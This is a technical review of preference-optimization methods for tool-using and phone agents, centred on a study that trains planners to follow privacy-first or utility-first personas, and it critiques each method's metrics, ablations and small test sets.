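Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, use the agent itself to generate the missing rejected actions. At each step of an expert trajectory, the agent proposes four actions without carrying them out. The method removes proposals that it can't parse or that are equivalent to the expert's action, such as the same tool call with the arguments in another order. It then uses the remaining proposal to which the agent assigns the highest probability as the rejected action. If none remains, it skips the step. The agent generates new proposals in each of five rounds, so the rejected actions reflect its current mistakes.

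The loss is L_step plus 0.5 times a likelihood term on the expert action. Chen and Yuille divide β by the square root of the longer action's token count to keep long actions from dominating. Because both actions get the same divisor, their shared opening tokens cancel, which would not happen if each action were averaged over its own length.

They also train on several versions of each decision. Some versions rename the tools or change the action format, and others add an earlier mistake and its correction to the history. This discourages the model from learning to prefer a format instead of a decision.

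The tests cover single tool calls (StableToolBench), customer service with a simulated customer (τ-bench retail) and steps on recorded websites (Mind2Web). The table shows percentages averaged over three seeds for Qwen 3.5 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. GRPO is an online reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts per task and compares their rewards.

| Training | StableToolBench, 2B | τ-bench, 2B | Mind2Web, 2B | StableToolBench, 9B | τ-bench, 9B | Mind2Web, 9B |
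|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1 | 18.0 | 35.4 | 78.5 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| SFT on the reformatted versions | 83.4 | 22.1 | 42.1 | 92.2 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| ETO | 85.3 | 28.5 | 48.5 | 92.5 | 20.9 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 85.0 | 32.1 | not run | 88.6 | 40.0 | not run |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 35.2 | 52.3 | 94.1 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

Agentic-DPO has the highest score in every column. Its widest lead over ETO is on τ-bench at 9 billion parameters, where ETO's score has a standard deviation of 11.8 points. Chen and Yuille attribute this instability to learning from whole trajectories.

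The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unit of preference, because Agentic-DPO also uses a different source of rejected outputs, a likelihood term and reformatted data. Without the reformatting, Agentic-DPO's 2-billion-parameter model still scored 88.0% on StableToolBench, above ETO's 85.3%. But it scored 76.6%, below ETO's 81.3%, when Chen and Yuille reworded the tool descriptions and requests. Agentic-DPO's lead on the reworded tests may therefore come from the reformatting rather than the step-level pairs.

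The τ-bench scores are also open to some doubt because Chen and Yuille trained on the benchmark's released retail trajectories and tested on its original released tasks, and they don't state whether the training and test tasks overlap.

Their test of the likelihood term is more useful for choosing among the five objectives, because it changes only the loss, not how pairs are built. Removing the term lowered StableToolBench accuracy from 90.9% to 72.5% for the 2-billion-parameter model, and from 76.5% to 62.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Both results are about 10 points below SFT on the reformatted versions. Training with the preference loss alone evidently damaged skills that SFT had taught, even with a reference model. Skipping SFT before preference training reduced accuracy to 0%, because the agent no longer wrote actions that the evaluation could read.

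The likelihood term may account for most of the training signal. In Chen and Yuille's simplified analysis, which treats an action as one choice, the preference loss initially has a gradient of magnitude β/2 = 0.004 on the expert action's logit. If the agent already picks that action half the time, the likelihood term's gradient has magnitude 0.25, about 60 times as large. The ablations don't include a run that continues SFT for equally long without the preference loss, so part of the gain over SFT could come from extra training.

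The method assumes that any action different from the expert's is worse. For a persona, this holds only if the expert trajectory follows that persona, so each persona would need its own expert trajectories. If the privacy-first and utility-first trajectories each served as the expert for their own persona, the same start screen would yield two pairs with the chosen and rejected actions swapped.

### ECPO: rewriting unsatisfactory replies

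If an agent rarely produces the preferred action, sampling from it won't supply a good chosen output. *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses another model to write one. Its agent recommends books, games and local businesses in conversation with a simulated user, whose persona GPT-4o inferred from real reviews.

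The simulated user scores each reply out of 5 for flexibility, coherence and guidance, and explains the score. If the score is below 4, a second model uses the explanation to make limited changes to the reply. The revision becomes the chosen reply and the original the rejected one, both for the same point in the conversation. Feng and colleagues then run DPO on these pairs.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs from 500 simulated conversations per dataset and tested it on 100 new tasks in each. Success means recommending the item the simulated user had in mind. For the win rate, GPT-4o compares the dialogue with that of an agent based on GPT-4o mini. All figures are percentages.

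| Training | Books, success | Books, win rate | Games, success | Games, win rate | Yelp, success | Yelp, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54 | 48 | 41 | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| DPO, rewrites from general instructions | 50 | 54 | 37 | 54 | 42 | 48 |
| DPO, rewrites from each reply's explanation (ECPO) | 56 | 57 | 41 | 55 | 45 | 63 |

ECPO raised the win rate by 9 to 16 points and left success about the same. Persona training should have this effect, changing the agent's manner but not its success. With 100 tasks, though, a drop in success of several points could go unnoticed. Rewrites based on general instructions lowered success slightly on all three datasets, which suggests that feedback on the specific reply matters.

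The win rate uses the same three qualities as the training feedback, and the same simulator plays the user in training and testing. Human annotators also preferred the trained agent to the GPT-based one, so the gain isn't only an artefact of the automatic judge. But nearly every user wants flexibility and coherence, so the experiment doesn't test whether the agent would behave differently for two users who want opposite things.

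Feng and colleagues also compared ECPO with methods that label whole conversations, which helped only a little, and with methods that simulate several continuations of each turn, which made the agent worse. These methods differ from ECPO in how they produce the preference pairs as well as in how they train the agent. The researchers suggest that SimPO or KTO could replace DPO on the same pairs, but they don't test this.

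### Success rewards and personas

In ETO's 2024 experiments, PPO, an established online reinforcement learning method, lowered Llama-2-7B's score on seen ALFWorld tasks from 60.0 to 22.1. However, *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.8% success on ALFWorld for Qwen2.5-7B trained with PPO, against 77.6% with GRPO. Its own variant of PPO reached 96.1% with less memory. The two studies used different base models, and *SAPO* didn't test offline pairs, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the training method.

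Agentic-DPO tied with GRPO on τ-bench, which allows a more direct comparison. Each Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while each GRPO step took 13.6 times as long because the agent had to complete new conversations throughout training. Because Agentic-DPO is offline, it learns only at states that occur in expert trajectories, a weakness Chen and Yuille acknowledge. If an agent's own mistake takes it to an unfamiliar screen, it has no training examples for that screen.

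Both browser trajectories pass a success test, so neither PPO nor GRPO can learn a persona from success alone. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, which leaves 0 for every attempt if all succeed. If some attempts fail, training can favour the wrong route. For example, if each step works 98% of the time, a four-step trajectory succeeds in 92% of attempts and a six-step one in 89%, so training for success favours the direct route for every user.

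The reward therefore has to include the desired behaviour. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R2A*, do this for an "accountable professional", who asks for missing information, admits when a task is impossible, questions false premises and changes position only for good evidence. Each training task has a label for the right behaviour, such as asking a question or answering directly. The reward is

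R = c₁m + c₂mq,

where m is 1 if the response shows the labelled behaviour and 0 otherwise, q is the quality with which it does so, and c₁ and c₂ are weights. A good answer earns nothing if the task called for a question.

SFT first teaches Qwen3-8B who this professional is, which principles apply when, and what complete examples look like. GRPO then trains the model without the persona in its input. The table compares the result with the original model, a fixed persona prompt, and GRPO without SFT. The first two rows show how often the model chose correctly between answering and asking, and the third shows how often it refused requests in a test of excessive refusal.

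| Test (%) | Original model | Persona prompt | GRPO only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers when it has enough information | 73.0 | 54.5 | 99.9 | 77.3 |
| Asks when information is missing | 71.0 | 82.2 | 0.0 | 85.1 |
| Refuses (lower is better) | 21.5 | 69.5 | 56.9 | 43.7 |

The prompt made the model ask more often, even when it didn't need to. The two training stages together improved results both when the model needed to ask and when it didn't, and the resulting model beat the original in 10 of 12 tests. However, refusals doubled, which was a drawback of the persona.

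This is a single fixed persona, and the right behaviour depends only on the task. A phone agent would need labels that depend on both the task and the user, and a reward for completing the task. Without that completion reward, an agent could open an incognito window and be rewarded without ever reaching the video.

In that test, the model trained with GRPO alone always answered instead of asking, even though asking was rewarded. One possible reason is that GRPO can only learn from behaviour that occurs in its samples. If all eight responses to an incomplete request are direct answers, they all earn 0 and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. An agent that almost never opens an incognito window would have the same problem. Offline persona pairs include the incognito trajectory from the start, so training can raise its probability even if the agent would never have tried it.

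## The five objectives compared on privacy personas for phone agents

Lin and colleagues trained the same phone agent on such pairs with each of the five objectives and measured how well it followed a privacy-first and a utility-first persona. With all five, the agent matched recorded steps about as well as it did with SFT alone, and none raised the study's main adherence score above SFT's. DPO and IPO, which use a reference model, did better for privacy-first users than CPO, ORPO and SimPO, but the test set is so small that the difference may be due to chance.

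### 151 tasks, each done twice

The Privacy Preference Dataset covers 151 tasks in shopping, payment, browsing, food delivery, sharing, accounts, backup and reservations. Annotators did each task twice on a phone, once in each role, which gave 302 trajectories and about 8,200 steps. Trajectories average about 27 steps, far more than in the browser example. Each step consists of the action, a screenshot, the screen's structure as text and a short description such as "tap the search bar".

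Eight annotators worked about 40 hours each, or roughly an hour per trajectory. They followed rules for each of the two personas, and a second annotator checked every trajectory against those rules. Each pair had to contain at least one action that clearly separated the personas. The labels therefore reflect the annotators' rules, which real privacy-conscious users may not share.

How the personas differ depends on the task. In browsing tasks, they differ at a few clear decisions, such as whether to accept tracking. In account and file tasks, privacy-first users tend to save files locally, while utility-first users tend to sync them to the cloud. In purchases and bookings, both take nearly the same steps and differ on smaller matters, such as whether to reuse stored details.

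### Padding with no_action

Because privacy-first trajectories often have extra steps, Lin and colleagues pad the shorter trajectory of each pair. A language model helps to find where the two diverge, a person checks the result, and a placeholder step called no_action fills the gaps until both have the same number of steps. An invented version of the browser pair would look like this:

| Position | Privacy-first trajectory | Utility-first trajectory |
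|---|---|---|
| 1 | launch Edge | launch Edge |
| 2 | open an incognito window | no_action |
| 3 | refuse tracking | accept tracking |
| 4 | enter the address | enter the address |
| 5 | load the page | load the page |
| 6 | clear the browsing traces | no_action |

Lin and colleagues pad trajectories to equal length because, they say, DPO-style training needs it. Trajectory-level DPO doesn't need equal lengths, and Song and colleagues used it without padding. Padding helps when comparing trajectories position by position, but it also lets the model lower its loss without learning the persona.

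In the privacy-first example, the padded trajectory is the rejected one. If the SFT model gives each no_action a log-probability of −10 and training lowers it to −19, the two placeholders widen the margin by 18. With β = 0.1, the pair's weight under DPO falls from 0.5 to 0.14, although the agent is no more likely to open an incognito window. In the utility-first example, the placeholders are part of the chosen trajectory, so training makes them more likely. A model could thus learn to distinguish the personas by writing no_action for one and avoiding it for the other, without learning any protective action.

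Nobody has measured how much this happens. All five objectives lowered the agent's score for protective actions under the privacy-first persona. The shortcut could explain the drop, but so could other causes.

### How the agents were trained

The system has a planner, which writes steps in words, and an executor, which carries them out on the phone. Lin and colleagues trained and tested only the planner, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. They first trained it with SFT, then trained the resulting model separately with each of the five objectives on the same preference pairs.

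Both trajectories for each task went into the same split (training, validation or test), so an agent couldn't score well on a test task by memorizing the other persona's trajectory during training.

All five objectives start from the same SFT model, although ORPO was designed to work without a separate SFT stage. If Lin and colleagues kept ORPO's likelihood term, ORPO trained on the recorded trajectories a second time, as did CPO.

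### What the scores measure

The step success rate (SR) is the share of generated steps that match the recorded trajectory for the same persona. The evaluation first checks whether the action types match and then whether the two steps mean the same thing. It averages the results within each trajectory and then over the test set.

SR is a weak measure of how well an agent follows a persona. Suppose the privacy-first and utility-first trajectories for a task each have 27 steps and differ in only two. An agent that always took the utility-first route would still match 25 of the 27 privacy-first steps, for an SR of 93%.

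Two persona adherence scores look at the relevant actions. PAS-S concerns protective actions, such as refusing a permission, and PAS-U concerns convenient actions that expose private data. Both are ratios that relate the agent's trajectory to the recorded one. The good direction depends on the persona:

| Score | Privacy-first | Utility-first |
|---|---|---|
| PAS-S (protective actions) | higher is better | lower is better |
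| PAS-U (convenient but privacy-exposing actions) | lower is better | higher is better |

Compliance is the average of the two scores that should be high, PAS-S under privacy-first and PAS-U under utility-first. Non-compliance is the average of the two that should be low.

Persona distinction (PD) is the share of test tasks on which changing only the persona gives two valid agent trajectories with clearly different priorities. PD and the adherence scores rely partly on automatic judgements of meaning. Lin and colleagues used the same prompts for every method and checked a subset by hand, but they don't report how often the checks agreed.

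### Results

The table gives all the scores, with "P" for privacy-first and "U" for utility-first. Arrows show whether higher or lower scores are better. TIPO is Lin and colleagues' own method, a variant of DPO that gives more weight to steps that express the persona.

| Training | SR, overall ↑ | SR, P ↑ | SR, U ↑ | PD ↑ | PAS-S, P ↑ | PAS-U, P ↓ | PAS-U, U ↑ | PAS-S, U ↓ | Compliance ↑ | Non-compliance ↓ |
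|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.29 | 44.08 | 34.50 | 48.15 | 16.13 | 88.89 | 65.31 | 78.57 | 40.72 | 83.73 |
| SFT | 65.17 | 70.21 | 60.13 | 59.26 | 35.60 | 37.04 | 38.12 | 32.38 | 36.86 | 34.71 |
| DPO | 65.34 | 70.31 | 60.37 | 59.26 | 28.20 | 14.81 | 35.67 | 46.67 | 31.94 | 30.74 |
| IPO | 65.44 | 70.04 | 60.84 | 62.96 | 29.02 | 37.04 | 42.09 | 39.52 | 35.56 | 38.28 |
| CPO | 65.00 | 68.63 | 61.36 | 48.15 | 19.73 | 61.73 | 48.82 | 39.52 | 34.28 | 50.63 |
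| ORPO | 65.48 | 69.65 | 61.31 | 48.15 | 17.26 | 54.32 | 43.90 | 46.67 | 30.58 | 50.50 |
| SimPO | 64.11 | 67.60 | 60.62 | 62.96 | 25.07 | 51.85 | 46.69 | 37.14 | 35.88 | 44.50 |
| TIPO | 65.60 | 69.08 | 62.11 | 66.67 | 42.85 | 29.63 | 49.59 | 15.71 | 46.22 | 22.67 |

SFT raised SR from 39.29% to 65.17%, which was almost all of the gain. After preference training with the five objectives, SR ranged from 64.11% (SimPO) to 65.48% (ORPO). Preference training evidently didn't damage the planner's ability to write sensible steps, which was one of the risks of likelihood displacement. The chosen trajectories could still have lost probability without affecting SR, but we can't check this because Lin and colleagues don't report log-probabilities.

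All five objectives have lower Compliance than SFT. SimPO comes closest, at 35.88 against 36.86, and ORPO is lowest at 30.58. Only DPO improves on SFT's Non-compliance. On PD, IPO and SimPO are slightly above SFT, DPO is level with it, and CPO and ORPO match the untrained model's 48.15%.

TIPO leads on overall SR, Compliance, Non-compliance and PD. The paper's text ranks it second on privacy-first SR, but the table shows it fifth, behind DPO, SFT, IPO and ORPO. This error matters little because TIPO trails DPO by only 1.23 points.

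### Why Compliance misleads on its own

The untrained model has a Compliance of 40.72, higher than SFT and all five objectives, because it takes convenient actions whoever the user is. Its PAS-U is 65.31 under the utility-first persona, which counts towards Compliance, and 88.89 under the privacy-first persona, which counts only towards Non-compliance.

An agent could score higher than TIPO on Compliance while ignoring the persona. If it copied every recorded convenient action and never took a protective one, its Compliance would be (0 + 100) / 2 = 50.

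Subtracting Non-compliance from Compliance removes most of this advantage. The difference is also the average of two simpler differences, one for each persona:

| Training | Privacy-first: PAS-S minus PAS-U | Utility-first: PAS-U minus PAS-S | Compliance minus Non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −72.76 | −13.26 | −43.01 |
| SFT | −1.44 | +5.74 | +2.15 |
| DPO | +13.39 | −11.00 | +1.20 |
| IPO | −8.02 | +2.57 | −2.72 |
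| SimPO | −26.78 | +9.55 | −8.62 |
| CPO | −42.00 | +9.30 | −16.35 |
| ORPO | −37.06 | −2.77 | −19.92 |
| TIPO | +13.22 | +33.88 | +23.55 |

SFT also beats all five objectives on this measure. DPO almost ties with it overall, but only because DPO's good result for privacy-first users offsets a poor one for utility-first users. SFT is close to neutral for both groups.

The difference is still a rough measure, since a point of PAS-S and a point of PAS-U don't stand for the same number of actions. More seriously, an agent that copied every recorded trajectory perfectly may get a Compliance minus Non-compliance of about 0. Lin and colleagues define the ratios in words, and the most natural reading is that they divide the agent's number of protective actions by the number in the recorded trajectory for the same persona. On that reading, the agent would score 100 wherever a ratio exists, including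 on the scores that should be low.

SFT's scores look a bit like this, with all four between 32 and 38, as if the agent reproduced about a third of the persona-related actions of either kind. If this reading is right, a low Non-compliance score means that the agent avoids certain actions more strictly than the annotators did, which may not be what a user wants.

### The split by reference model

Under the privacy-first persona, DPO and IPO have the best SR, the highest PAS-S and the lowest PAS-U of the five objectives. The gap is widest on PAS-U, where DPO scores 14.81 and IPO 37.04, while the three reference-free objectives score between 51.85 and 61.73. A privacy-first user would probably notice this difference more than any other in the table, because PAS-U measures actions that expose private data.

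Under the utility-first persona, the order reverses on PAS-U, where a higher score is better. CPO, SimPO and ORPO score 43.90 to 48.82, compared with 42.09 for IPO and 35.67 for DPO.

These results suggest that the reference-free objectives made the agent more inclined to take convenient actions regardless of persona. Compared with SFT, all three raised PAS-U under both personas, while DPO lowered it under both. DPO also raised PAS-S for utility-first users, which again looks like general caution, but lowered it for privacy-first users.

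Pairs with swapped labels are supposed to prevent such shifts. CPO can still favour one side at the start of training, and in the browser example it favours the longer, privacy-first trajectory. But Lin and colleagues' CPO agent shifted in the opposite direction. Padding may have reduced the imbalance, and something else must have outweighed any that remained.

### Is the reference model the cause?

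A reference model could help by keeping the policy close to the SFT model, which already treated both personas fairly evenly. Liu and colleagues describe a comparison in which the original DPO consistently beat two variants without a reference model, although neither variant was CPO, ORPO or SimPO. *Pre-DPO* (2025) attributes SimPO's lower robustness to its lack of a reference constraint.

The results only partly fit this explanation. The average change in the four adherence scores relative to SFT was 4 points for IPO, 10 for SimPO, 12 for DPO, 14 for ORPO and 15 for CPO. IPO stayed close to SFT, as expected of an objective with a target margin and a reference model. DPO moved further than SimPO, so its low PAS-U can't come from staying near SFT. But these scores measure behaviour, not probabilities, and DPO's policy could be closer to SFT than SimPO's in KL divergence, which Lin and colleagues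 don't report.

The likelihood term is another candidate, since CPO and ORPO have one and show the highest Non-compliance and the lowest PD of the five. For chat, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a likelihood term added to DPO at weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best AlpacaEval 2 result at 0.03. At 0.5, the term was already about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. CPO's original weight is 1, which may leave the preference loss with too little influence. But Chen and Yuille's agents did much worse without their likelihood term, weighted at 0.5, so the best weight for chat may be too low for agents.

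SimPO has no likelihood term, but its PAS-U under privacy-first is also high. The term could explain why CPO and ORPO did worse than SimPO, but not why SimPO did worse than IPO. The term itself may have done harm, or the agents may have trained for too long on the same small set of trajectories. A run that continued SFT for as many steps as the preference training would help to separate these two explanations, but the study did not include one.

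Using one learning rate and one β for all five objectives could also produce this split, even if the reference model had no effect.

### Missing settings

Lin and colleagues state that all methods used "consistent training settings" apart from the objective. They don't report the learning rate, number of passes, β, τ, λ or γ for the five objectives, or mention tuning them separately. Using the same settings for every objective could make the comparison unfair, because a β of 0.1, which is ordinary for DPO, is far too low for SimPO, and a learning rate that suits DPO may be too high for SimPO.

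It is also unclear whether the DPO baseline compares whole trajectories or individual steps. The paper defines DPO over whole trajectories, then breaks it into steps with one loss for each aligned position. A figure contrasts this step-level version with TIPO, but the results table labels the baseline only "DPO". The two versions can behave quite differently. With one loss per trajectory, a large margin on one step reduces the weight of the whole pair, whereas the step-level version weights every position separately and makes each no_action its own training example.

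Another difficulty with the step-level version is that its formula evaluates both actions at a position in the same context, but the agent is on different screens after the trajectories diverge. At position 6 of the browser pair, the context can contain an incognito window or a normal one, but each action fits only one of them. The same question of which unit to compare applies to IPO, CPO, ORPO and SimPO.

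The code would settle most of this, but in June 2026 Lin and colleagues' abstract on Hugging Face still listed its release as planned, and the page linked to no model or dataset.

### How much 27 tasks can show

Lin and colleagues don't state the size of the test set, but the PD scores suggest it has 27 tasks. The scores of 48.15%, 59.26%, 62.96% and 66.67% correspond to 13, 16, 17 and 18 out of 27. With at most 151 tasks, only multiples of 27 produce all four scores. A test set of 54 is possible, but it would take up more than a third of the data.

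TIPO's results by category partly support the smaller number. Its PD is 66.67% on browsing tasks, 80% on account and file tasks and 62.5% on transactions. If there are 27 tasks and 18 successes, the three categories must contain 6, 5 and 16 tasks, respectively. Weighting TIPO's privacy-first PAS-S by these counts gives 42.84, almost exactly the 42.85 in the main table. But the same weighting gives an overall SR of 67.0% instead of 65.6%, so some of the scores must use a different average.

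With 27 test tasks, each task accounts for 3.7 percentage points of PD. The five objectives range from 48.15% to 62.96%, a difference of four tasks. Even if SimPO had succeeded on every task where CPO did and on four more, a sign test (which computes how often a fair coin would give a result at least this one-sided) would give a p-value of 0.125.

Some of the adherence scores may be averages over even fewer tasks. All the utility-first PAS-S values are multiples of 1/210, which is very unlikely for averages over 27 tasks but possible for averages over 7, 10 or 14. The average may leave out tasks whose recorded trajectory contains no protective action, because a ratio to that trajectory would be undefined. If only seven tasks remained, a single one could move the score by 14 points, about as much as the gap between SFT and DPO.

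The privacy-first PAS-U values show the split by reference model most clearly. They are all multiples of 1/81, which is consistent with 27 tasks scored in thirds or nine tasks scored in ninths. The 14.8-point gap between IPO and SimPO would then equal four tasks out of 27, or slightly more than one out of nine.

If the order of the five objectives were random, DPO and IPO would take the top two places on a given score one time in ten. They do so on several scores, but these all come from the same generated trajectories and are far from independent. The split between these two and the other three is a reasonable hypothesis for a larger study, but choosing an objective because of it would be unwise.

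Lin and colleagues report one figure per method, without repeated runs or confidence intervals. The figures can therefore reflect chance in training as well as in the choice of test tasks, and rankings at this model size have also been unstable in text comparisons. The training set is small too. The 27 test tasks leave 124 for training and validation, which gives at most 248 preference pairs if each task supplies one pair per persona.

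SR is calculated from more data, but its differences are also much smaller. If the 54 test trajectories are of average length, they contain about 1,470 steps, so the 1.4 points between ORPO and SimPO correspond to about 20 steps. Even if the steps were independent, each SR would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, and steps within a trajectory are not independent.

### Matching steps and finishing tasks

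SR is measured by comparing the planner's steps with one recorded trajectory per persona, so two agents with an SR of 65% could finish very different shares of their tasks. If every mismatch caused the task to fail, an agent with a 65% chance of matching each of 27 steps would finish about one task in 100,000. If most mismatches were harmless alternatives, it might finish most tasks.

Many mismatches are probably harmless. *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents that uses a similar score, gives the example of pressing the system's back button instead of the app's. Both lead to the same screen, but only one matches the recording. Lin and colleagues' check of meaning would accept a differently worded step but might reject a different route.

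Studies of agents that operate screens disagree about how well such scores predict success on a live device. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are weak predictors during reinforcement learning, because several actions can be right but the recording contains only one. In *UI-S1* (2025), scores on two benchmarks with recorded actions correlated only weakly with results in live environments. *OpenCUA* (2025) reports a clear positive relation, but its benchmark accepts several plausible actions at each step and its live agents had only 15 steps to finish. Lin and colleagues' test is closer to those in the first two papers, since it has a single recording for each persona.

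Live agents can also recover from mistakes. *UItron* (2025) found that the same models completed more tasks in live Chinese phone apps than in a test on recorded steps, where one wrong step fails the task. Agents trained with the five objectives might differ in how well they recover. An agent that has learned to avoid a normal browser window may be unable to recover once it is in one, and comparing written steps wouldn't reveal this.

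The nearly equal SR values therefore show that the five objectives preserved the agents' ability to match the recorded steps about equally well, but not that the agents would finish equally many tasks. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) uses mock apps in which code can check individual form entries, instead of matching steps. It found that completing a task and completing it in a way that respects privacy are distinct abilities, and that no model was best at both of these and also at reusing saved preferences in later sessions. The most persistent fault was filling in optional personal details, which resembles the untrained Qwen model's tendency to take convenient actions for privacy-first users. Running the five trained agents in such apps would directly measure both task completion and privacy-respecting completion.

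## TIPO: weighting the steps that express the persona

Lin and colleagues' Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization (TIPO) had the best Compliance, Non-compliance and PD in their comparison. It modifies step-level DPO with a weight that gives more influence to steps that express the persona and a gate that switches off some of the positions that contain placeholders.

### Why treat steps differently

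Lin and colleagues argue that two personas differ on only a few steps of a long trajectory, so the many neutral steps can obscure those differences. They also argue that the no_action placeholders add noise.

The first argument depends on how well the two trajectories are aligned. Identical steps cancel if the loss evaluates them in the same context, so neutral steps interfere only when their text differs. This can happen when an annotator describes the same tap in two ways or when the alignment is off by a step.

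Suppose a pair has 27 steps, of which 2 express the persona and 15 others differ only in wording. With equal weights, the persona steps get 2/17 of the total push at the start of training, or 12%. If the persona steps have a weight of 1 and the 15 others have a weight of 0.25, the persona steps' share rises to 35%.

### A separate β for each step

TIPO starts from the DPO margin at position t:

m_t = log(π(a_t⁺ | s_t) / π_ref(a_t⁺ | s_t)) − log(π(a_t⁻ | s_t) / π_ref(a_t⁻ | s_t)).

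If the chosen step is a real action, the loss at that position is

L_t = −log σ(β w_t m_t).

The weight w_t comes from a rule-based score of how strongly the step expresses the persona, and an exponent κ controls how quickly the weight falls for lower scores. For example, κ = 2 turns a score of 0.5 into a weight of 0.25. The gate g_t is 0 if the chosen step is no_action and 1 otherwise. The gradient at each position is then

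−g_t β w_t σ(−β w_t m_t) ∇m_t.

The weight appears both as a multiplier and inside the sigmoid, just as β does. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the same construction with a separate β for each pair of chat replies, and proves that fixed weights outside the sigmoid can't reproduce it. The table shows the difference for a persona step with a weight of 1 and a neutral step with a weight of 0.25. The figures are gradient sizes without the common factor β.

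| Scaled margin βm | Persona step | Neutral step, weight inside the sigmoid | Neutral step, weight outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.109 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.080 | 0.012 |

At a margin of 0, the persona step gets four times the gradient of the neutral one. At a scaled margin of 2 it gets only about 1.3 times as much, and beyond 2.3 the neutral step gets the larger gradient. If the weight were outside the sigmoid, the ratio would stay at 4 to 1.

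Whether training reaches a scaled margin of 2.3 depends on β, which Lin and colleagues don't report. With β = 0.1, the unscaled margin would have to reach 23, a large margin for one step. With β = 0.5, it would only have to reach 4.6, slightly less than the margin of 5 that raised the probability of the incognito window from 20% to 97% in the earlier example.

A low weight also loosens the tie to the reference model, because it multiplies β, which sets how strongly the loss penalises drift from that model. If 80% of labels favour one step and β = 0.1, the best margin is 13.9 for a weight of 1 and 55 for a weight of 0.25. TIPO therefore moves the persona steps faster at first but would eventually let the neutral steps drift further. He and colleagues describe a smaller β as tighter anchoring to the reference model. That fits the smaller early updates, but at DPO's optimum a smaller β allows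 more drift.

### The gate works in one direction

In the padded browser pair, the privacy-first trajectory opens an incognito window at position 2, where the utility-first trajectory has no_action. For the privacy-first persona, the incognito step is the chosen step, so the gate is open and training makes that step more likely. The gate is closed for the utility-first persona because its chosen step is no_action, so the position has no gradient.

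The same happens at position 6, where only the privacy-first trajectory clears the browsing traces. Only position 3 trains the difference in both directions, because one trajectory refuses tracking and the other accepts it. TIPO can thus teach the agent to add a protective step where the other branch has none, but it gives no gradient at positions where the right choice is to omit that step.

The gate stops the agent from learning to write no_action as a preferred step, but it doesn't remove no_action as a rejected step. At position 2, the loss therefore compares the incognito window step with a placeholder instead of the agent's real alternative, tapping the address bar.

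This makes the comparison less useful. Suppose the agent picks one action from a short list, and training raises the chosen action's logit and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, leaving the others unchanged. A margin of 5 against a placeholder that the agent almost never writes then raises the probability of the incognito window from 20% to only about 75%, because half of the margin comes from making the placeholder even less likely. The same margin against the address bar raises it to 97%.

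Under the utility-first persona, TIPO's PAS-S is 15.71, the lowest of all methods, compared with 46.67 for DPO. These results don't show the excess of protective steps that one would expect the one-way gate to leave in the utility-first trajectories. Positions where both branches have a real action may supply enough signal, but the score may also rest on very few tasks.

### What the weights and the gate contribute

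Lin and colleagues removed each component in turn. "P" again stands for privacy-first and "U" for utility-first, and higher is better in every column.

| Training | SR, overall | PAS-S, P | PAS-U, U | Compliance | PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.34 | 28.20 | 35.67 | 31.94 | 59.26 |
| Gate only | 65.26 | 29.84 | 41.20 | 35.52 | 59.26 |
| Weights only | 65.59 | 40.54 | 37.32 | 38.93 | 62.96 |
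| Both (TIPO) | 65.60 | 42.85 | 49.59 | 46.22 | 66.67 |

The gate alone adds 3.6 points of Compliance, the weights alone add 7.0, and together they add 14.3. The two components seem to help different users. The weights account for nearly all of the gain in protective actions under the privacy-first persona. For convenient actions under the utility-first persona, the weights alone add less than 2 points, and adding the gate brings another 12.

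The placeholders may explain this. Most of the chosen no_action steps belong to the shorter, utility-first trajectories. If the score marks a position as important for the persona when one side has a protective step and the other has a placeholder, weights without a gate train the agent at full strength to write no_action. A gate would prevent this, and the weights could then favour real convenient actions.

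The evidence for this is weak. Each row is apparently a single run, and the gain in PD from DPO to TIPO amounts to two of the 27 test tasks. Removing the weights lowers SR by 0.34 points, or about five steps in the whole test set, though Lin and colleagues call the drop clear. The ablation also leaves out the two adherence scores for which lower is better, so it doesn't show which component produced TIPO's low Non-compliance.

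The paper leaves unclear whether the DPO row refers to whole-trajectory DPO. If it does, the table also lacks a baseline that uses step-level margins without the weights or the gate, and part of the gain in the other rows could come from comparing steps instead of trajectories.

### Results by type of task

Lin and colleagues break down TIPO's scores by category. The last column is the number of tasks implied by the PD scores.

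| Category | SR, overall | PAS-S, P | PAS-U, U | Compliance | PD | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing and interaction | 59.85 | 49.84 | 56.78 | 53.31 | 66.67 | 6 |
| Accounts and files | 59.17 | 96.89 | 27.94 | 62.42 | 80.00 | 5 |
| Transactions | 72.17 | 23.33 | 51.47 | 37.40 | 62.50 | 16 |

Transactions have the highest SR and the lowest Compliance. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the many steps that the two personas share in purchases and bookings. Transactions are the weakest category for privacy-first users, with a PAS-S of 23.33, even though purchases involve addresses and payment details.

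For accounts and files, the agent is very good at protective actions and poor at convenient ones. It may prefer local storage for everyone, but it also produced clearly different trajectories for the two personas on four of the five tasks. Without the category scores for Non-compliance, it's hard to tell whether it has this preference.

Lin and colleagues conclude that TIPO generalises well across categories. The differences in PD are small for samples of this size, since one more failure on accounts and files would lower the score from 80% to 60%. But the Compliance scores differ by 25 points, and there are no category results for the other methods, so the table can't show where TIPO improves on DPO.

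### Labels the other objectives didn't get

TIPO's weights mark which steps express the persona. Models trained with DPO, IPO, CPO, ORPO and SimPO had to learn this from a single label per pair of trajectories. TIPO's lead may therefore come from the added supervision rather than from better use of the same data.

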